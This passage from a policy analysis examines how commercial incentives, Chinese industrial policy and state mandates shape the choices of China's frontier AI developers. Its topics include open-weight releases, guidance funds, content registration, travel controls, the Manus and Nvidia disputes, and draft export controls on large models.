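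They also found that the strategy depends on what else a company sells. Alibaba promotes Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and can earn money when customers run it on Alibaba's cloud. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud of their own, so they have worked with other companies' clouds and customers' own servers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly installed versions of DeepSeek's models. These installations spread DeepSeek's name and bring it feedback, but public figures do not show how much it earned from them.

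The companies' licences also reflect commercial thinking. Alibaba restricted use of its largest Qwen2.5 model in 2024, then let anyone use and resell Qwen3 a year later. Moonshot required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi K2, giving up a fee in exchange for publicity in large products.

Outside developers also improve open models without charging. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that outside developers had trained further. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class, and small models gained the most.

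Jin and colleagues also connect openness to US chip controls. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers copied more language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them, an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. This is only a correlation, and it concerns people who use open software rather than the companies that decide whether to publish a model. But a commercial link is plausible, because a company without enough chips to serve every customer can still gain users by publishing its weights and letting others supply the computing.

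Meinhardt and colleagues say competitive pressure from successful open models led Baidu to switch from proprietary to open release in 2025. It is hard to charge for a closed model when customers can download a rival of similar quality. Baidu, like Alibaba, also had a cloud business that could benefit from a popular free model.

The large groups have kept some of their models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of September 2025, only through its own services, and Baidu did the same with Ernie 5.0 two months later. ByteDance has published some smaller models but kept its leading Doubao models closed. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) lists Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters but does not specify whether anyone can download it. Meanwhile, Zhipu and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies towards more open ones. The difference makes commercial sense, because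 a company with a large cloud or a popular app can already reach customers, while a start-up has to get noticed first. It also suggests that openness could shrink as start-ups become established, whatever the government wants.

### The ambition to build general intelligence

Some founders also want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of mental work. This aim is distinct from profit and service to the state.

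In interviews with the Chinese technology outlet 暗涌 in 2023 and 2024, Liang Wenfeng described AGI as DeepSeek's goal and curiosity as a main reason for pursuing it. Liang said venture capitalists were a poor fit because they needed to sell their stakes and wanted products quickly, and called open release more a matter of culture than of business. Liang held the same position in May 2026, when outside investors were about to join. According to an unnamed source quoted by Jiang, Liang told them that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

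Founders have reasons to say they are pursuing AGI whatever they believe. It attracts researchers and helps explain to investors why they should wait for a return. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also named AGI as the company's main goal, but his argument that it could transform a large part of the world economy was partly a sales pitch. Liang's words deserve more weight because DeepSeek's behaviour fits them. For years it took no outside money and put little effort into consumer products, even after R1 made it famous.

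The ambition is partly tied to national feeling. In the 2024 interview, Liang argued that China should start contributing original technology and stop relying on what others had invented. This is a kind of patriotism, but it is very different from taking orders from the state, and a researcher in any country might want that country to be known for discoveries.

For treaty partners, this third motive could be harder to deal with than greed. Evidence that competitors are complying would do little to restrain a founder who wants to find out what lies above the ceiling. A fine might not work either, at least at DeepSeek, where the other shareholders could not outvote Liang if they wanted more caution. But Liang still needs chips, electricity and staff, all of which a government can cut off.

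### What market pressure alone would explain

Market pressure is enough to explain the price cuts, the search for customers abroad, and the pattern of start-ups publishing their best models while large groups keep theirs closed. The state may also have influenced any of these, but none of them is evidence that it did. A training run above an agreed ceiling would not be evidence of state influence either, if the company then sold the model. Zhipu spends more than twice its revenue on research and grows by making better models, so it would have a commercial motive to exceed the ceiling even if no one in the government wanted it to.

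Commercial pressure could also lead companies to support a limit on AI development. If every serious competitor had to stop at the same level, Zhipu and MiniMax could spend less on research and keep more of what their customers pay. But each company would still gain from being the only one to exceed the limit, so its managers might sincerely support the limit while looking for a chance to break it.

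Zhipu says it runs models on about 100,000 Chinese chips, and MiniMax is adapting its M3 model to run on them. Export controls make this a sensible precaution for any business, but Chinese industrial policy also calls for it, so the choice of chips is weak evidence of either commercial or state motives.

A large model that never reaches customers would be much harder to explain commercially. DeepSeek might train one out of curiosity, and Alibaba could afford to keep one for its own engineers. Zhipu or MiniMax would be using scarce computing power on a model that earned nothing, and somebody else would probably be paying for it.

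## How does industrial policy steer their choices?

Industrial policy is the use of public money, procurement, infrastructure and rules to develop chosen industries. Much of China's industrial policy influences what companies do by changing which choices make money, without giving them orders.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips, but not for those that ran on foreign ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese chip needs 40 per cent more electricity than an Nvidia chip for the same work. A job that uses 100 yuan of electricity on Nvidia chips would then use 140 yuan on Chinese chips at the normal price, but only 70 yuan at half price. The discount gives even a manager who cares only about profit a reason to buy the chips the government favours, though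 it may not decide the choice, because electricity is only one of the costs of computing.

Officials also act as brokers. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes how Chinese policy gives favoured firms better access to inputs that the state controls and helps them find buyers, skilled staff and research partners. An introduction to a first large customer may be worth more to a start-up than a grant.

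### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. It called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the plan redirected existing government venture funds rather than creating a new funding system. The number of these funds had been growing by an average of 238 a year. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, though the plan came too late in the year to explain all of the increase.

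In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named the first members of what became known as the national AI team and assigned each a field. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) lists self-driving vehicles for Baidu, "city brains" (systems for managing traffic and other services) for Alibaba's cloud division, medical imaging for Tencent and speech technology for the voice-recognition company iFlytek. Eleven more companies had joined by 2019. The ministry was largely endorsing businesses the companies had already chosen. Alibaba had launched a city brain in Hangzhou in 2016, and Baidu had been working on self-driving cars for years. None of the assigned fields was large language models, which frontier developers now compete to build.

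Carnegie divides the years since 2017 into four periods: a "Go-Go Era" of investment and light regulation until early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, a catch-up period after ChatGPT appeared, and a "Crossroads Era" that began with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. In the first period, officials mostly thought of AI as a set of separate applications, such as facial recognition. Chinese leaders' confidence in their country's technology rose and fell with the economy until the fourth period, in which they have regained confidence even though the economy is weak.

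The current programme, AI Plus, aims to put AI into every part of the economy. The government first outlined it in its 2024 work report, and the State Council published a detailed plan in August 2025. That plan called for the usage rate of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan then made AI Plus a central part of national modernisation. The five-year plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies, including chips.

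Analysts disagree about how much this policy aims at the frontier. Johnson (2025) argues that the party-state has written artificial general intelligence (AGI) into its plans for modernising the country, and that it sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as helping each other. Chan (2025), in *China's AI industrial policy*, finds that policymakers are not focused on winning a race to AGI, although some companies, including DeepSeek, are. The published targets fit Chan's view better, because they measure how widely people use AI and include no capability target for the best model. If Chan is right, a ceiling on frontier training would set back the state's plans less than those of DeepSeek or Zhipu. But the state's interest in the frontier may have grown in 2026, because state-linked investors put far more money into DeepSeek in October than in June.

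### What the state offers, and on what terms

Most of the figures in the table come from *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) and *From Vouchers to Visas* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025). Several figures cover all industries because China does not publish a separate total for AI.

| Instrument | Known size | Who decides | What a company must do |
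|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan in registered capital at the end of 2024, all industries | Central agencies set priorities; local governments and fund managers pick companies | Often reinvest locally, and buy back the stake if it misses a target |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | A fund that two central ministries set up | Work in the AI supply chain, from chips to applications |
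| Computing vouchers | Usually $140,000 to $200,000 each; up to 8 million yuan in Zhejiang | Provinces and cities | Spend the voucher on data-centre time |
| Model vouchers | Up to 100 million yuan a year in Shenzhen | Provinces and cities | Buy access to a model that its developer has registered with the internet regulator |
| Cheap power | Up to half of the bill | Provinces and cities | Use Chinese chips |
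| Government procurement | 2.5% of GDP in 2024, all goods and services | The agency that is buying | Meet technical and security requirements |
| Direct grants | 182 billion yuan in 2025 to companies listed on mainland exchanges | Mostly local governments | Qualify for a named programme |
| Talent programmes | 1.6 to 3 million yuan for a top recruit in Shenzhen | Central bodies and cities | Hire people who qualify; some districts require years of service |

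The guidance funds are the largest instrument, but no single official decides where their money goes. In 2025 two central agencies launched a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan, which puts money into three regional funds. These invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, who choose the companies. Wang finds that each layer adds its own demands. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so they often require a company to bring money back into the local economy. Fund managers want to sell their stakes quickly. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let the investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target such as a listing date, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Such terms push a company towards early revenue and an early listing,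 even though the central government says it wants patient investment.

Start-ups accept such terms partly because they have few alternatives. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20 per cent in 2023. By 2024 state capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money in venture funds. Wang attributes the decline in foreign participation to tension with the United States, including US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Those limits may therefore have given the Chinese state more influence over start-ups.

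The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* interprets the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek as a way to encourage models that run well on Chinese chips, which would increase demand for those chips. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the fund's origins, and the fund's small share of the votes at DeepSeek would not let it force the company to build such models.

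The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that computing vouchers are too small to pay for a frontier model. Even Zhejiang's maximum of 8 million yuan is about 0.4 per cent of what Zhipu spent on research in the first half of 2026. Model vouchers may be more useful to the large developers, because they subsidise the developers' customers. They also give developers a commercial reason to register their models, because customers cannot spend vouchers on unregistered ones.

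The state can use procurement to favour domestic suppliers without paying grants. Under standards that the State Council issued in September 2025, goods made in China get a 20 per cent price advantage in bidding for government contracts. A Chinese-made server offered at 120,000 yuan would be treated as costing 96,000 and would beat an imported one at 100,000. State-owned enterprises bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, compared with the government's 3.5 trillion, so policies that require these enterprises to try new domestic equipment can create a large market quickly.

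Tax relief mainly helps companies that make a profit. A recognised high-tech company pays 15 per cent tax on its profits instead of 25 per cent, and can deduct twice what it spends on research. At the 15 per cent rate, the double deduction saves it 30 yuan in tax for every 100 yuan spent on research, instead of 15. Zhipu and MiniMax make losses, so they gain little from this for now, while Alibaba and Tencent can use it immediately.

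### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim examined how these forms of support work at the 15 companies in the national AI team. They used annual reports, corporate constitutions, policy documents, procurement contracts and a few anonymous interviews, and compiled ownership figures as of December 2024 by hand. They sorted this evidence by the state's three roles and illustrated each with cases. This method can show how state influence might work, but not how much it changes what companies do.

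The state held an average stake of 6.17 per cent in the 15 companies. This average is misleading because ten had no state equity and one, the surveillance company Hikvision, had 41.6 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent, with three state-invested companies in its text and five in its table. The figures generally cover only the listed parent company, so golden shares in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent count as zero.

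Cheng and Lim argue that even small state stakes can bring influence. When the state-owned China Mobile invested in iFlytek, for example, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with a seat for a China Mobile nominee. They infer that such seats make companies more attentive to state priorities, but do not identify a decision that a state-appointed director changed.

Local governments regulate companies more with money and permission than with punishment. In 2022, Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially, before any national law had settled who would be liable for an accident. By 2024, Baidu had more than 400 of them there. Companies also influence the rules. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, used his seat on a national political advisory body to propose policies that would help self-driving cars reach the market.

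The most original part of the paper concerns the state as a buyer. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues had found that companies with public-security contracts went on to develop more commercial products too, and attributed this to their access to government data. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts and found strict limits on keeping that data. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to the railway police in Nanjing, had to hand over its source code, return all data and delete its own copies. Huawei faced a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if it kept data from a cloud project for Sichuan's government.

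Cheng and Lim suggest that the contracts instead encouraged innovation through funding and strict specifications. This is reasonable, but a contract records only what a company promised, and Cheng and Lim accept that informal data sharing may happen. A handful of contracts is also weak evidence against a pattern that Beraja and colleagues found across many companies. The dispute matters less for language models, which learn mostly from public text. Of the nine frontier developers most relevant here, the sample includes only Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

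*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US think tank RAND, covers the whole industry, from chips to applications. It also describes private companies as the main source of progress, with the state helping through research, talent, subsidised computing and support for applications. It is more critical of the results than Cheng and Lim, who mostly describe a working partnership. It finds that AI chips are allocated to companies inefficiently, and that US export controls remain a bottleneck that the state struggles to overcome even with massive support.

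It also identifies a conflict between policy and profit. A developer with too few chips has to choose between improving its next model and preparing for tighter sanctions, for example by moving its software to Chinese hardware. The state gains if every company prepares, but a company that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. A subsidy can cover part of the cost of that delay. Neither study establishes how differently the companies would have behaved without support.

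### Zhipu's money from the cities

Zhipu is an example of commercial and policy goals supporting each other. For years it needed far more money than it earned. In March 2025 it announced more than 1 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu, while its revenue for the first half of that year was about 190 million yuan. Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve businesses in the surrounding region, which is the kind of local benefit a city can use to justify the investment.

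At that time, most of Zhipu's revenue still came from installing models on customers' own servers, and some of those customers were public bodies. The public contracts gave Zhipu income and the government a domestic supplier. Before listing in Hong Kong, Zhipu had to file with China's securities regulator, as any mainland company must before it lists abroad. The listing brought in private money and gave the cities a way to sell their stakes. The shares then rose so far that any city fund still holding its stake at the end of August had a large paper profit.

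It is hard to find a decision in this history that Zhipu made only for the state. The company wanted to build large models anyway. The public money probably mattered mainly because it kept Zhipu going until software developers started paying for its models by the token. Even its use of Chinese chips, the choice that most clearly serves policy, also protects it against export controls.

The effect of a government signal is easier to see at Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou that is not a frontier AI developer. According to Wang, Unitree was little known until the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023. It then quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors, and later applied for a stock market listing at a valuation of 42 billion yuan. Investors in other countries were also becoming interested in robots, so the guidelines may not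 be the only cause.

### Why cities back rival champions

An official in Hangzhou gets little credit for a company that succeeds in Beijing. DiPippo and colleagues find that economic growth is still the main factor in local officials' promotions, although the central government has added other criteria. A successful AI company also brings tax revenue and jobs. Each city therefore has good reasons to support its own developer, even when the country already has plenty.

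Cities also compete for national projects. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a cool climate and cheap hydropower, began promoting cloud computing in 2011. It later became a hub in Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national project to build data centres where power is cheap. The project has eight hubs and ten clusters, according to DIGITIMES (2025). Other provinces could see from Guizhou's success that building early might win central support.

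Letting cities compete and experiment saves the central government from having to choose the winning company in advance. The same approach helped build China's solar and electric-vehicle industries. But in July 2025 Xi Jinping criticised local governments for all promoting AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

The clearest evidence of waste is in data centres. Wang reports that developers and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and backers have scrapped more than 100 projects. China also had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Robin Li called this a significant waste of resources, especially computing power, though Baidu, which he heads, would benefit from fewer competitors.

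Guidance funds have wasted money too. Prosecutors have accused managers of the national chip fund of embezzlement. A study that DiPippo and colleagues cite found that only 26 per cent of guidance funds had reached their target size by 2021.

Wang argues that this waste still serves the state's purposes. When too many companies compete for the same customers, prices fall, adoption speeds up, and the survivors are pushed to sell abroad. About 400 of China's 500 electric-vehicle ventures closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020, but the remaining companies became very competitive. The argument is weaker for frontier models. DeepSeek set off the 2024 price war and made China's best-known breakthrough without any outside investment, so neither depended on a guidance fund choosing the right company. Idle data centres are also of little use to a developer that needs thousands of good chips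 in one place.

### Relabelling ordinary business

If the state pays companies to pursue its priorities, they have a reason to describe their existing work as serving those priorities. The best evidence that Chinese companies do this comes from outside AI. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a reduced tax rate for high-tech companies that spend a minimum share of their sales on research. Using tax records, they estimated that about 24 per cent of the research spending companies reported was ordinary expenses relabelled as research.

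Those records date from around 2010, and a frontier developer has less need to exaggerate its research spending, which is often its largest cost. It could more easily relabel the purpose of its work, for example by presenting an ordinary office assistant as a contribution to AI Plus. DiPippo and colleagues find that companies have an incentive to signal agreement with state priorities in order to obtain resources, but they do not measure how often AI developers do so. Policy language in a company's grant applications or public statements is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

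Direct grants to companies listed on mainland exchanges have also shrunk, from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025. In March 2026 the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer, aiming to stop them from outbidding one another. DiPippo and colleagues find that the party-state is relying more on mandates, such as requirements to buy domestic technology. Mandates cost the public budget much less than subsidies because the companies and institutions that have to comply bear most of the cost.

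## What can the state order the companies to do when it costs them money?

Unlike subsidies, which companies can decline, state mandates are legally binding. Chinese authorities have standing powers over which AI services companies offer, what data they hand over and which of their employees may go abroad. A few public conflicts give some idea of what happens when the use of these powers costs a company money.

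### Registration and content rules

A company can train a model in China without asking the internet regulator, but it has to satisfy the regulator before offering the model to the Chinese public. The generative AI measures of 2023 require providers to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes every large chatbot.

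Providers must also uphold "core socialist values". Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, lists content they must prevent, including content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard set a test for these duties. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Without the second limit, a company could have passed with a model that refused nearly everything.

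Chinese AI companies comply with the state's testing and filtering requirements, even though they have to pay for the work and it makes their products less attractive to some foreign customers. Yaqiu Wang cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, or repeated the official position. No leading developer is known to have openly launched an unregistered chatbot in China.

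These rules would do little to enforce a ceiling on training, because they exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The regulator might not learn that a model exceeded the ceiling until its developer wanted to sell it.

### Data, security and intelligence law

Several laws require companies to help the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security services. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must hand over data that these services need for national security or a criminal investigation, once the services have obtained internal approval. The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. A developer might cite that ban if foreign inspectors asked for its training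 logs.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the most disputed of these laws. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights.

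Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2017 the China specialist Murray Scot Tanner interpreted them as a broad obligation to help with intelligence operations, and US officials later used similar arguments against the telecoms company Huawei. Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law did not let the state force manufacturers to plant back doors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law, replied that this missed the point, because a company's ability to refuse depends on whether anything restrains the party-state in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that critics read too much into Article 7, but that its wording matters little because the authorities have other ways to apply pressure.

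Clarke and Daum are probably right that the state's leverage over companies matters more than the law's text. A company can sue a government agency in China, but the courts do not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The law is also narrower than public debate often implies. It concerns help with intelligence work, so it would be an odd basis for ordering a company to train a larger model or buy Chinese chips. There is no well-documented public case of an AI developer receiving a request under the law, but because of the duty of secrecy, this is weak evidence that none has.

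### Permission to travel

China has long required senior managers of state enterprises, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics to get approval before going abroad. In 2026 it began to apply similar controls to private AI companies. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that some top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have needed approval since earlier in the year. In September officials told some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. The controls are not a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear whether the family requirement covers everyone who needs approval. Bloomberg's sources expect the controls to extend to more people.

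Separate State Council rules, in force since 15 September, apply to people the authorities accuse of wrongdoing. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology may be unable to leave the country. Those who engage in illegal activities abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that officials could define the offences loosely, and that only actual cases would show outsiders how the power is used.

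Staff who cannot travel freely are less able to meet foreign customers, raise money or recruit. Even so, the companies have not objected in public, and judging by the available reports, the state has got what it wanted. But Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may now have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad, and the companies would lose those who leave. The travel controls would also make it harder for an engineer to report a treaty violation to a foreign government, especially if the engineer's family is still in China.

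### Ant Group and the easing that followed

Conflicts between companies and the state usually become public because a company resists, a foreign partner is involved or officials want to make an example of someone. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a manager drops a plan after a call from an official, or when a ministry gives way, so the known cases over-represent open conflict. They may also over-represent victories for the state, because companies have little reason to publicize their own.

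The best-known conflict came before the current generation of AI models. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest stock market listing in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 2 November the regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules for online lending. These would have required a lender to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank, and Ant was funding about 2 per cent. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November.

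The regulators had a real concern, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks took most of the risk. But they had known this for years, and the timing suggests the speech mattered too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing.

Ant accepted the decision and reorganised under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan that July. A share buyback at the time valued Ant at about $79 billion, compared with more than $300 billion at the planned listing price.

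As growth weakened in 2022, leaders then began to promise technology companies more predictable treatment. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and a law to promote private business followed in May. No company is known to have negotiated this change, but the crackdown had frightened investors, and China needed private companies to provide jobs and growth. A single company may be unable to resist an order, but the damage to the whole industry limits how often leaders want to give one.

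### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website. It built the agent on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

In April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. By late September Meta had begun to separate its operations and data systems from those of Manus, Newtalk reported.

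The state prevailed here over an American buyer and a company based in Singapore. Meta's reasons for complying are not public, but it had much more at stake in China than the purchase price, since advertisers there brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024. Manus's founders were Chinese citizens, and part of their technology came from their work in China. A frontier developer that moved its headquarters abroad to escape a limit on training would probably be vulnerable in the same ways, at least while its founders or staff had ties to China.

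### Nvidia chips

Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips because they are powerful and most AI software already runs well on them. In 2025, this preference came into conflict with the official push for Chinese chips, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. The regulator published no such order, but Nvidia's accounts support the reports. It sold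 only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and its finance chief said that large expected orders had not come through, citing geopolitical issues and competition in China.

The companies later regained some access to American chips. Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had instructions to keep it out, and then, about two weeks later, that the Chinese government had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The government may have relented because Chinese factories could not replace the H200, or it may have planned from the start to ration imports. Either way, it insisted on deciding who could buy the chips but did not insist on a complete ban.

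Technical difficulty can weaken an official request, as DeepSeek's experience shows. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. According to the report, DeepSeek tried but ran into persistent faults and lost months. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and still used Huawei's to run the model. There is no sign that officials punished DeepSeek for going back, probably because they also wanted it to succeed.

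### User data sent to Claude

In a September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models, the American developer Anthropic alleged that Chinese competitors had sent Claude their users' conversations with the competitors' own models. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. That is very roughly 250,000 and 860,000 a day, respectively. Anthropic said the requests contained names, email addresses, company information and other confidential data from hundreds of users, in at least twelve languages.

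A developer could gain a lot from this because it can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is much cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. In February Anthropic, a competitor, had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that the Cyberspace Administration then summoned the heads of several leading AI companies and began examining DeepSeek and Moonshot in particular. The regulator was reportedly worried that the two had exposed confidential data to a foreign model. It has not announced a finding or a penalty, so it is too early to say who prevailed.

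If the report is right, a foreign company's evidence led a Chinese regulator within weeks to investigate two of the country's most admired AI developers. This is mildly encouraging for treaty partners who might one day give Beijing evidence of a violation. But this evidence concerned a harm that Beijing cares about, the leak of Chinese data. Nothing suggests that the regulator objected to distillation itself, which helps Chinese models catch up.

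### From closed meetings to export controls

The most detailed example of the state and the companies working out a costly rule concerns exports. In July 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, citing three unnamed people, that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which were attended by NDRC officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

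The officials discussed limits on both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. One source said the officials also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need a simple filing and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or within China.

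Fear of American AI was one reason for the talks. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding software flaws, against China. Broad limits would have been expensive for companies that relied on foreign customers or open releases.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

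The draft distinguishes between using a model and obtaining the technology behind it. A foreign customer that sends questions to a model over the internet receives only answers, but one that installs the model on its own servers has the model itself. The table combines the ministry's explanation, as reported in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, with details from an account affiliated with state television.

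| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Offer a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Release restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
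| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar help |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Export a model trained on "core data" | Banned |
| Export an agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
| Export AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Banned |

"Core data" is a legal category for information that bears on national security, vital parts of the economy or other major public interests. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence regardless of its size.

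The draft also has thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) takes them from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television. A model would qualify if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world.

A rough calculation shows how high the first threshold is. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

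6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models are larger, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would exceed the second threshold. The third would cover a small but very capable model until enough competitors had overtaken it, though much would depend on whose ranking officials used.

None of these thresholds limits training. A company could build a model of any size and sell access to it from China. But a developer would need to know how much computing a model had used in order to tell whether it needed a licence, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep records that an AI agreement could also use.

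### The first registrations

The ministries imposed a registration requirement before the consultation had ended. From 16 October, companies had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The last case would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. The commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. Exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, and must declare the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

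Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. MiniMax confirmed the next day, in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models. The announcement is the only source for DeepSeek, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

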